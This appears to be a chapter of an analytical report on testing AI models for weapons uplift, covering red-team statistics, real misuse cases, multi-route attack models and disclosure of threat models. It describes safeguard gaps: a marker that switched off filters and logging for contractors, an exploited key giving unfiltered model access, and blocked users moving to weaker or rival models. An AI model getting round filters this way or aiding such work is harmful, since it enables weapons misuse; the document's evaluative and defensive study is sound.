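A developer needs many test attempts to show that very few attackers would get through. If none of 60 testers beats the safeguards, the true success rate could still be about 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the 1.5 percent from the previous section, the developer would need 199 failures in a row by people as skilled and persistent as the attackers it worries about.

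### The filters that were not running

None of this testing would have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters, because the affected contractors didn't have to get past the filters. According to The Next Web, their exchanges carried a marker meant for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging, so none of them reached the people who review suspicious conversations.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed the protections on its stronger models, including real-time filters and manual vetting of users who were exempt from them. It judged the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic assumed in its threat model that anyone without an exemption would be subject to the filters, but at the time about 50,000 contractors hired by outside vendors had unfiltered access without an exemption. Anthropic now acknowledges that many vendors' screening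 could not have stopped even the low-skilled attackers in its threat model. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, for example in red-teaming.

Anthropic later searched for misuse and found nothing clearly concerning, but it checked red-teamers' transcripts less thoroughly than those of other contractors. The search flagged about 378 transcripts from red-teaming exercises as high risk, and staff read a random 30 of them. They also read all 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither red-teamers nor Anthropic's own teams. Across both groups, they found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations.

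The sample of 30 transcripts is the weak part of the check. Red-teamers write messages that look like misuse because that is their job, and Anthropic thought an attacker could have been hired as one. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had come from someone with harmful intent, a random 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. A reader might also fail to recognize the intent in a transcript they read. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and nothing in the check contradicts that.

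It nevertheless changed its February verdict from very low to low, and said it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely. There had already been another gap on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available this way without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. Mowshowitz responded that if someone claimed to have got around the filters, he would now suspect they had reached the model by a route that had none.

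The contractors also fall outside the wording of Anthropic's recommendations for known weapons. In the July 2026 edition of its policy, the recommendations still cover attackers who use its "product surfaces" or steal the weights. On an ordinary reading, a contractor on a feedback platform does neither.

### What to state, and what survives a change

A threat model that mentions only "users" would have missed this case. Access has to include these facts:

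- every version of the model that exists, including those for staff, contractors and testers, and who can reach each one;
- the safeguards that run on each version, and how the company would notice if one stopped;
- who checks the people with special access, and which attackers those checks could stop;
- whether the attacker can only send messages to the model or can also retrain and copy it;
- how much computing the attacker can use;
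- which other models he could use instead, and on what date.

When one of these facts changes after the test, the effect on the verdict depends on whether the verdict relied on it. In February, Anthropic also judged the risk from novel weapons to be low because Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help. The missing filters did not weaken that argument, but the verdict on known weapons relied on filters, so the company's evidence did not apply to the 50,000 people whose service lacked them. Similarly, if someone stole the weights of a model whose safety case consisted of tests of its public service, those tests would not apply to the stolen copy. The developer would have to rely on results with the safeguards off, if it had kept them up to date.

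A verdict about marginal risk can become wrong even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. In the invented trial, the uplift fell from 30 points to 8 because attackers could use a rival's model. Suppose instead that the rival's model was a hosted service with poor filters, and that the rival fixed them. Attackers would lose their alternative, and the first company's model would account for all 30 points. The company would have to rerun the comparison to find this out, and it could act on the result only if it still controlled its model.

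## Records of real misuse: scenarios that are too narrow

After a release, a developer can also learn that the people misusing its model are not the kind it tested with. OpenAI has published reports on real misuse since February 2024, and Anthropic published three in 2025.

Most tests for biological and chemical weapons assume the attacker is a beginner, including the large laboratory trial, Amazon's trial and the four question sets behind OpenAI's High threshold. Company policies cover a wider range of attackers. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. For CBRN weapons, four policies did not describe the attacker. Three (Amazon's, G42's and Google DeepMind's) described only people with little skill or modest resources, and the other five also mentioned experts or highly skilled groups.

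### Who used Claude for risky biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of countries, institutions and biological agents.

| Who | Work | Claude's part | What the filters did |
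|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a shared AI platform, with work planned at a military institute | Making a virus more harmful in order to study it | Editing research papers | Blocked a grant application, but not the later editing |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Weeks of planning, data analysis and editing | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones |
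| A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Studying how some viruses evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported program | Designing molecules based on natural toxins, with medical aims | Building a catalog and design software | Mostly did not block it |
| A researcher in a national program | Redesigning toxins by computer | Research help, and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | Mostly did not block it |

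All five cases involved working scientists, unlike Amazon's participants, who had at most an unfinished science degree. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same research could help a team develop a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic could not tell which purpose the work served. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described the cases as "potential plots", which is stronger than what Anthropic wrote.

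The assumption about beginners shaped the safeguards as well as the tests. Anthropic designed its filter to keep beginners away from known weapons, so it let through most of the work in the two toxin cases. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a scientist's intentions, and that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only to vetted users.

These cases are poor evidence about how common each type of attacker is. Anthropic chose its most notable examples. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that will miss a beginner working alone. The cases do show that skilled people with laboratories use these models for dual-use work and hide their identities to do it.

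The records also suggest that the models mostly saved these people time. In the second case, Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical. Neither of the company's thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, covers a scientist who already has the expertise and uses a model to finish sooner.

### Beginners, criminals and rocket builders

OpenAI's records include people who look much more like the assumed beginner. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", and some of the instructions were simple enough for a high school student. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It says it does so when it finds a credible danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds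 that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that fall.

Asking a question falls far short of attempting an attack, and some of these users may have been curious or writing fiction. Most of the questions were about poisons. A poisoning usually threatens one or a few people, far below the harm levels in the companies' frameworks, so the main tests were not designed to cover the most common type of request in this record.

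The two companies' records probably differ partly because of how people get caught. Anthropic points out that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, because skilled people can make their questions look like ordinary research. A search for requests that state a harmful purpose will therefore find mostly beginners.

Cyber records support the assumption that unskilled attackers matter. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker, several individual criminals and a state espionage operator had each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A year before Anthropic's finding, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up their old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Models improved a lot between the two reports, which may explain the difference,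 though the companies also had different users.

Anthropic's report describes six cases of work on conventional weapons, a category that most companies' frameworks don't cover. Four involved software for the weapons themselves, and two involved procurement or intelligence. One group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programs, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why it had failed. The group already had hardware and some expertise, so software was probably one of its bottlenecks. Tests for CBRN weapons, computer attacks and AI research would not have measured this help. Anthropic has since built evaluations for conventional weapons and for locating military targets.

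### What past plots add

Past plots are a second way to check scenarios. The totals that Gupta and colleagues used for Amazon's trial help estimate how often plots succeed, but they don't show who the plotters were or why they stopped. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, so outside evaluators rely heavily on a few famous cases.

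*How to solve AI biosecurity*, an online essay, begins its history of rogue actors with a religious cult that contaminated food at ten Oregon restaurants in 1984 to keep people from voting in a local election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. A scenario that assumed a lone attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would have had the wrong actor and the wrong goal.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and trained scientists. It tried for several years to use biological weapons and failed, then killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon. An evaluator who had studied only its biological program would have correctly predicted that the program would fail, but would have wrongly concluded that the group was harmless.

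Police can also cause a plot to fail. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Aum Shinrikyo, Iraq and the Soviet Union as programs in which the threat of an inspection or police activity could lead people to stop work, move equipment or destroy their stocks. Participants in a laboratory trial can work for eight weeks without such interruptions, so in this respect the trial makes an attack look easier than it is.

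### Is laboratory skill a lasting barrier?

Many scenarios assume that beginners will fail because they lack tacit knowledge of laboratory work. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who made explosives without formal training in chemistry. They also talked with three AI models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus in the laboratory.

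Their conversations show that a model can describe the steps, but not that a beginner could carry them out. The Norwegian case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to be well known, and because making explosives is a different task from growing a virus.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, arguing that some skills belong to a whole team and that no member could write them down. Soviet scientists sent a factory in Kazakhstan detailed instructions and samples for a biological weapon from the institute that had designed it. The factory took five years to achieve production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of further experiments. A beginner also can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong.

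The Soviet factory had no adviser who could answer questions at any hour, so the case doesn't show what a good AI model could do. The large laboratory trial is more direct evidence, and it partly supports each side. AI did not help more beginners finish, but many of them grew cells without it. Laboratory skill may be a serious barrier at some stages and a minor one at others.

Practical laboratory work may also be a barrier only for some attackers. In an earlier version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey objected that benchmarks overlook the help that AI gives to people who are already skilled. All five of Anthropic's biology cases involved such people. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions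 and judge the answers. It also describes experiments in which a laboratory robot successfully followed instructions written by an AI model. If machines take over more of the laboratory work, scenarios that assume the attacker lacks manual skill will become outdated.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks existing assessments are too narrow and exaggerate the danger. Brent and McKelvey also think they are too narrow, but that they understate it. Either error is possible, because a test that leaves out the later stages of a weapons program will make success look too likely, while one that leaves out other ways of completing a stage will make it look too unlikely.

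### Three routes to the same stage

Leaving out other ways of completing a stage is the error of an over-specified scenario, like the hardware shop owner's when she tests one make of back-door lock and ignores the windows. If an attacker can try several routes to the same stage, he fails only if every route fails. His chance of success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is his chance of success by the first route, p₂ by the second, and so on. Suppose there are three routes and each works 10 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so he succeeds 27.1 percent of the time. Now suppose a new AI model raises the third route to 40 percent and does nothing for the other two. The chance that all three fail drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 48.6 percent, and he succeeds 51.4 percent of the time.

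| | Route 1 (tested) | Route 2 | Route 3 | At least one route works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| With the model | 10% | 10% | 40% | 51.4% |

An evaluator who tests only the first route will measure 10 percent both times and report no uplift, even though the model has nearly doubled the attacker's chance of success. A larger trial of the first route would only make her more confident in that result.

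The formula assumes that the attacker can try every route and that failing at one doesn't make failure at another more likely. If a single skill decides success on all three, his overall chance is only that of his best route, which the model raises from 10 to 40 percent. If he has time for one route and picks it at random, his chance rises from 10 to 20 percent. With or without these assumptions, the trial of the first route misses the whole effect.

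Anterola and colleagues use this formula for the first stage of a cyberattack, where an attacker can either trick an employee or exploit a software flaw. They multiply the result by the chances of success at the later stages, all of which the attacker must complete. Their main success rate comes from a 32-step simulated attack in which every run starts from the same entry point so that evaluators can compare models. A model that had become much better at tricking employees would therefore get the same score as before.

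### Attackers who change their plans

An attacker may also choose a route because someone has blocked another one. Risk analysts have argued about this problem in estimating terrorism risk. After the September 11 attacks, US officials often multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence, much as AI researchers now multiply attempts, success rates and harm. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized this formula, partly because it assigns a probability to an attacker's actions, even though an intelligent attacker chooses them by looking at the defenses.

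A committee of the US National Research Council made a similar objection that year in its review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The department had represented terrorists' choices as fixed probabilities, and the committee wanted it to model terrorists as people who choose actions to achieve a goal. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the flaws.

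An invented example shows how much this can matter. Attackers succeed 30 percent of the time by route A and 25 percent by route B, and 80 percent of them currently use A. Their average success rate is 29 percent. A government then closes route A. If analysts assume that attackers won't switch routes, they will predict that the success rate falls to 5 percent, because only the 20 percent who already use B can still succeed. But if everyone switches to B, the rate falls only to 25 percent.

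In the first biology case in Anthropic's report, the platform's operator regained access within days of losing its accounts, and later sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. In the second, the researcher switched to Claude's weakest models, though Anthropic thinks its stronger models would have helped much more. A safeguard can therefore be worth having even when attackers get around it, but a developer can't estimate its value by assuming that everyone it blocks gives up.

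People also combine models without being blocked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general AI system and a specialized biology tool may together have abilities that are hard to see when evaluators test either one alone. A scenario in which one person uses one model covers neither case.

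### Wider tests and their costs

The obvious remedy is to test several scenarios for each threat, and nuclear regulators already expect operators to consider all credible combinations of an attacker's characteristics. But each added scenario requires more participants. With the usual error rates, detecting a rise in success rate from 10 to 40 percent takes about 29 people in each of two groups, or 58 for one route. Testing three routes takes 174, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Nobody can list every route, so a developer that tests three may still miss a fourth.

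Evaluators can run fewer tests by designing scenarios that overlap. If two scenarios have the same planning stage and differ only in how the attacker gets materials, one test of planning can cover both. This works only when the planning stage is the same. Planning by a lone beginner may have little in common with planning by a team of scientists.

They can also test an ability that many routes need. In the example of the three routes, suppose that every route also depends on a planning stage that the attacker completes half the time. His overall chance of success falls from 27.1 percent to about 13.6 percent. A model that ensures that he completes this stage raises his chance back to 27.1 percent, and a test of planning will detect that help whichever route he takes. But the test won't detect a model that helps only with the third route, even though that model raises his overall chance nearly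 as much, to 25.7 percent.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, makes a related argument in response to critics who said the real bottleneck was getting equipment and supplies. It argues that automation and outsourcing might remove that bottleneck, and that knowledge could help people get past it. Knowledge is useful on nearly every route, so it is sensible to test when nobody knows which bottlenecks will last. But, as with other question sets, a high score is hard to interpret.

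Reporting results separately for each type of actor would make results from mixed groups easier to interpret. Suppose half the participants in a trial are beginners who gain nothing from the model, while the other half have some university biology and gain 30 percentage points. The average gain is 15 points, which would fall below a 20-point limit even though the second group exceeds it. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately by user group and expertise. They distinguish lone actors, organized groups, insiders and states. States may gain relatively little because they can already do so much, but a small gain could matter more in absolute terms when a state has specialists and advanced laboratories to use it.

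Each extra category needs its own participants, and some are very hard to recruit. Even Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists were very small. No ordinary trial can recruit a state weapons program, so evaluators have to use expert judgment or substitute teams instead.

Developers should also revise their scenarios on a schedule, using what their investigators find. The new conventional weapons tests are a good example of misuse records leading to new evaluations. Anthropic organizes its risk reports by threat model and includes sections on changes since the previous report, which gives it a regular place to record new kinds of actors. But misuse reports arrive late and cover only what a company can see on its own service, and a developer that releases its weights gets hardly any such records. Developers therefore can't wait for an incident before revising their scenarios.

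### What a narrow result allows

Narrow tests do give a clear answer. Two teams that test the same actor, route and baseline should get similar results, whereas a team told to test for "biological uplift" can report almost anything. This is a good reason to run narrow tests, as long as the developer limits its conclusions to what it tested.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of a narrow scenario, in which beginners planned the reconstruction of a single virus but did no laboratory work. The developers wanted to know whether the AI model Beam gave more help than another model, Kimi K3. They acknowledged that the result might not apply to other biological threats, and said they had chosen the virus and the actor to give the most convincing evidence to the widest audience. But they concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat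 actors", and cited the small sample and an outlier as the reason for going no further.

The trial supports something like the claim that when beginners wrote plans for this virus, the developers did not find clear evidence that Beam helped them more than Kimi K3 did. The result is uncertain because the sample was small and included an outlier, and a trial of one virus does not support a statement about novices in general. The result is still useful for a decision about Beam's marginal risk, but it gives no information about trained scientists, other weapons or laboratory work.

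Positive results from narrow tests support stronger conclusions than negative ones. If the model gets the assumed actor through the whole pathway under realistic conditions, that one route is enough to establish the danger. If it doesn't, the test shows only that this route failed, and the attacker may have others. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

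Krueger's rule has an exception when the actor fails at a stage that every route shares. Otherwise, a negative result can justify leaving out extra safeguards for the tested route, but the developer needs other evidence before leaving them out for other routes.

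## Disclosure practice: how much of a threat model can be published

To tell whether a developer has claimed more than its tests support, outsiders need to know which route it tested, which actor it assumed, and what result counted as a pass. Some of this information would also help an attacker, so the developer has to decide which parts of its threat model to publish, which to share with a few trusted people, and which to keep private.

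### True information that helps an attacker

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. Specific data, such as a blueprint, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea if the person who hears it can work out the details. Drawing attention to something already public can also add risk. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for a good one, and experts who publish their greatest worries shorten that search.

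A good test depends on correctly identifying which stage stops most people and which mistakes ruin an attempt. An evaluator who designs one has therefore already worked out much of what an attacker would need to find out.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues apply Bostrom's idea to biology, where they think information is replacing materials as the main security concern. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece matters less when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, because finding it removes the most difficulty. In a threat model, that piece is the bottleneck, which may be a technique or practical know-how.

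The hazard also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are a few sophisticated groups, publishing something easy to discover adds little risk, since they probably know it or soon will. If they are many unskilled people, most of them may never have made even an easy discovery themselves. Drawing attention to a threat can also do harm by itself. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological program.

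### Three layers

The owner of the hardware shop could publish her description of the assumed burglar, his baseline and her pass-fail criterion without helping burglars. Adding that beginners usually fail at the lock would help them a little. Publishing which makes of lock her volunteers opened, and how, would teach people to break in.

| Layer | What an attacker learns from it | What a critic can't check without it |
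|---|---|---|
| Actor, baseline, harm level, decision rule | Almost nothing | Whether the verdict follows from the results |
| Stage tested | Where to spend his effort | Whether the test covers the real bottleneck |
| Exact tasks, answers and marking guides | Possibly instructions | Whether the questions and marking are any good |

This suggests that a developer can publish the first layer at little cost, name the stage in broad terms, and restrict the third layer.

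Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added already published scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. Google DeepMind could have included the human scores without giving an attacker any new information, and they change how the results should be interpreted.

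Anthropic's virology trials are a test of the third layer. Anthropic published the average number of critical failures and the thresholds it had set, so outsiders could see that a threshold changed from 4.5 to 1.8. They did not need the list of the 18 possible failures to see this, and an attacker could use that list as a checklist.

Amazon disclosed more about its 2026 trial than most developers do about theirs. Gupta and colleagues published the whole first layer, as well as summaries of their scenarios, which other companies withhold. Critics can find most of the trial's weaknesses, such as the lack of chatbots in the comparison group, from the first layer alone. The summaries add one important point, that the goal differed between domains. Amazon could have shown this by printing only each scenario's harm goal, which would have been less sensitive.

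The first layer of a threat model is not always safe to publish, because it includes access conditions, whose details can be sensitive. In early 2026, publishing that outside contractors could use Claude without its biology filters would have told attackers that they could seek unfiltered access by getting hired as contractors. Anthropic disclosed this gap in August, after closing it. Naming the type of weapon can also be unsafe if nobody has written about the threat, because it may give someone the idea. Naming known biological weapons is less likely to do so, because laws, company policies and news stories have discussed them for years.

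The US nuclear regulator publishes an outline of its assumed attackers but keeps their number secret, presumably because a group that knew the number could bring more people than the defenses were designed for. A capability test doesn't involve defenses that an attacker could try to overcome, so a developer can publish the assumed actor's skills and budget. It should be more careful about publishing how many hours a red team needed to get past its filters, since attackers could use that figure to plan.

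### Whether to hide the bottleneck as well

Some experts would keep the second layer private too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three groups by audience. The public gets the research question, the broad methods, a profile of the participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get "fully specified threat models" and detailed methods. Only people responsible for safeguarding the model see its specific weaknesses and the private datasets. For the most severe threats, the Forum wants full threat models to stay mostly private even within trusted networks.

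An invented example shows why the choice of bottleneck might deserve this protection. A pathway has five stages. An attacker has a 90 percent chance of completing each of the first four and a 10 percent chance of completing the fifth, so his overall chance of success is about 7 percent. He can get expert help with one stage. Help would raise his chance at the fifth stage to 90 percent but wouldn't improve the others. If he picks a stage at random, his average chance of success is 17 percent. If someone tells him which stage is weak, it is 59 percent.

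Now suppose the developer says only that the weak stage is one of the three that involve laboratory work. An attacker who chooses among those three succeeds 24 percent of the time. The broad label raises his chance of success by 7 percentage points, while the exact label would have raised it by 42. The broad label would not have helped him if he had already read that laboratory work is the hard part.

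For known biological weapons, an attacker could easily have read which stage is likely to stop him. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2014 book that practical know-how is a barrier, and OpenAI's system cards list laboratory troubleshooting as one of the main bottlenecks for novices. There is therefore little reason to withhold a broad label for the stage in a familiar area, but good reason to withhold a precise one. The reason is stronger when the assumed attackers are beginners, since experts are more likely to know where they are stuck.

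The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need more detail to check the claim and a model that can't help is less dangerous. A model's failure on a test does lower the risk of publishing details about that model, but a precise account of the hardest stage of an attack is just as useful to an attacker who gets help from a person.

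The Forum also lets the result affect what a developer publishes. A company that finds a dangerous ability may withhold most of the details and give only an overall risk level. But if it publishes its test methods for nine models in a row and omits them for the tenth, readers can guess what it found. A developer can avoid this by deciding what to publish before it sees the results, which is easier if it always publishes the first layer and never the third.

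### What developers have to disclose, and to whom

The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, lets a report leave out sensitive details without losing marks if the report states that the developer gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. Its examples of sensitive details include how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

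They also want one example question from each test, with parts blacked out if necessary. In their example, a reader can still see what kind of answer the question needs, roughly how long the missing passages are, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. A reader could use this to judge whether the test measures planning or recall.

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its risk reports for four reasons: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The July 2026 edition requires it to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. The February edition listed the same four reasons but had no such requirement. Stating the reason matters because only public safety relates to information hazards, and a company could otherwise redact an embarrassing method and let readers assume it was dangerous.

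At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report. Outside review is compulsory only if the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic could therefore redact the whole weapons analysis for a model below that threshold without triggering a compulsory review. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able since April to request an outside review even when none is compulsory.

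When a review does take place, Anthropic shows the reviewer everything except what the law or its own legal rights prevent it from sharing. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must also say whether they accept the stated reasons for the redactions and whether any redacted passage is relevant to their disagreements with the report.

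The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers who sign its safety chapter to give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a full report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if they send an interim one. They may redact only what national security laws require. This exception could matter a lot for weapons scenarios, because an American company that based them on classified intelligence might have to withhold the most important part.

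The public gets much less under the code. Developers must publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and it needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. A company could meet that standard without publishing a baseline or a pass mark. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a news report from an association of privacy professionals, reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

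Government institutes also see details that the public does not, because several developers share them before release. An institute can keep its own tasks private and still report the test conditions. When the UK's institute reported on its hardest simulated network, it gave the number of runs, the cost and its own configuration error. Readers could tell from this that the test had skipped a stage, even without a map of the network.

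### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a test harder to repeat. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 percent, on the Virology Capabilities Test, in a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where a model has to find every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A developer would have been wrong to argue from the first result that o3 was no more dangerous than o1, and only someone with the questions could have discovered the error.

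Withholding details of a threat can also delay the discovery that it is smaller than first thought, as a case from biology shows. In 2013 scientists announced a new type of a known toxin and reported that existing antitoxins didn't work on it. They left out its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which Lewis and colleagues explain also limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

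Readers also can't judge a pass mark if they know nothing about the questions. Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that a reader could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans, or for summaries or technical detail. Apart from concerns about attackers, there is a good reason to keep test sets private, because published questions end up in training data and spoil the test, but publishing one example would spoil very little.

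If a company keeps the wording of its threat model private, it can change that wording without outsiders knowing. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy, usually with the changes marked. It corrected its threshold for AI research less than six weeks after publishing the February edition, because readers had noticed that the sentence could mean two very different things. If the threshold had been private, the company could have used whichever meaning suited it. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, so outsiders have some reason to want more than a company's word.

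### Registering, reviewing and substituting

A developer can register its criteria privately with an outside party before a test, as the company does in McCaslin and colleagues' model answer. For gpt-oss, OpenAI registered its thresholds only internally, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept to them. OpenAI published its thresholds for GPT-6 Astra, which let critics see how few scientists some of them depended on.

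A developer can easily register a document without showing it to anyone by running the text through a standard program that produces a short code, then publishing the code. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so a reviewer who later sees the document can confirm that it is the original. The developer should add some random characters to the text first, because otherwise someone could guess a short criterion by trying likely versions. Publishing the code proves only that the text existed at that time. A developer could still register a bad criterion, or register several and reveal the most convenient one, unless it had to publish a list of everything it registered.

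Outside review has the best record so far, though that record is short. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review the February 2026 section on automated AI research, even though it had judged its models to be below the threshold that requires review. METR published its criticisms, including the miscounted survey answer, which someone who read only the summary would probably have missed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it released its reviews of both the original and the planned revision, with an explanation of the differences.

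METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and had seen no public reports of a model automating a whole field of research. A reviewer of a weapons section would have much less independent evidence. The METR review covered only AI research, so it does not show that the same arrangement would work for a biological threat model. In the closest precedent, GAO audited the US nuclear regulator and criticized the removal of weapons from the assumed threat, but did not name those weapons publicly.

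The third option is to publish a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises people who find a weakness to take as few steps as possible toward a real hazard and leave further work to professionals inside a classification system. The large laboratory trial of 2026 used harmless stand-in tasks, so the researchers could describe them and disclose that they had lowered a pass mark. Critics could argue about that change without learning anything dangerous.

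Using a harmless task in place of a dangerous one leaves unchecked the claim that the two are equally hard. Supporting that claim requires a step-by-step comparison, which belongs in the third layer. A cleared reviewer could read the comparison and publish a short opinion on whether the tasks are equally hard, much as McCaslin and colleagues propose for withheld details. None of the three company reports from spring 2025 included an example question or an outside statement in place of one, but all three came out before the standard.
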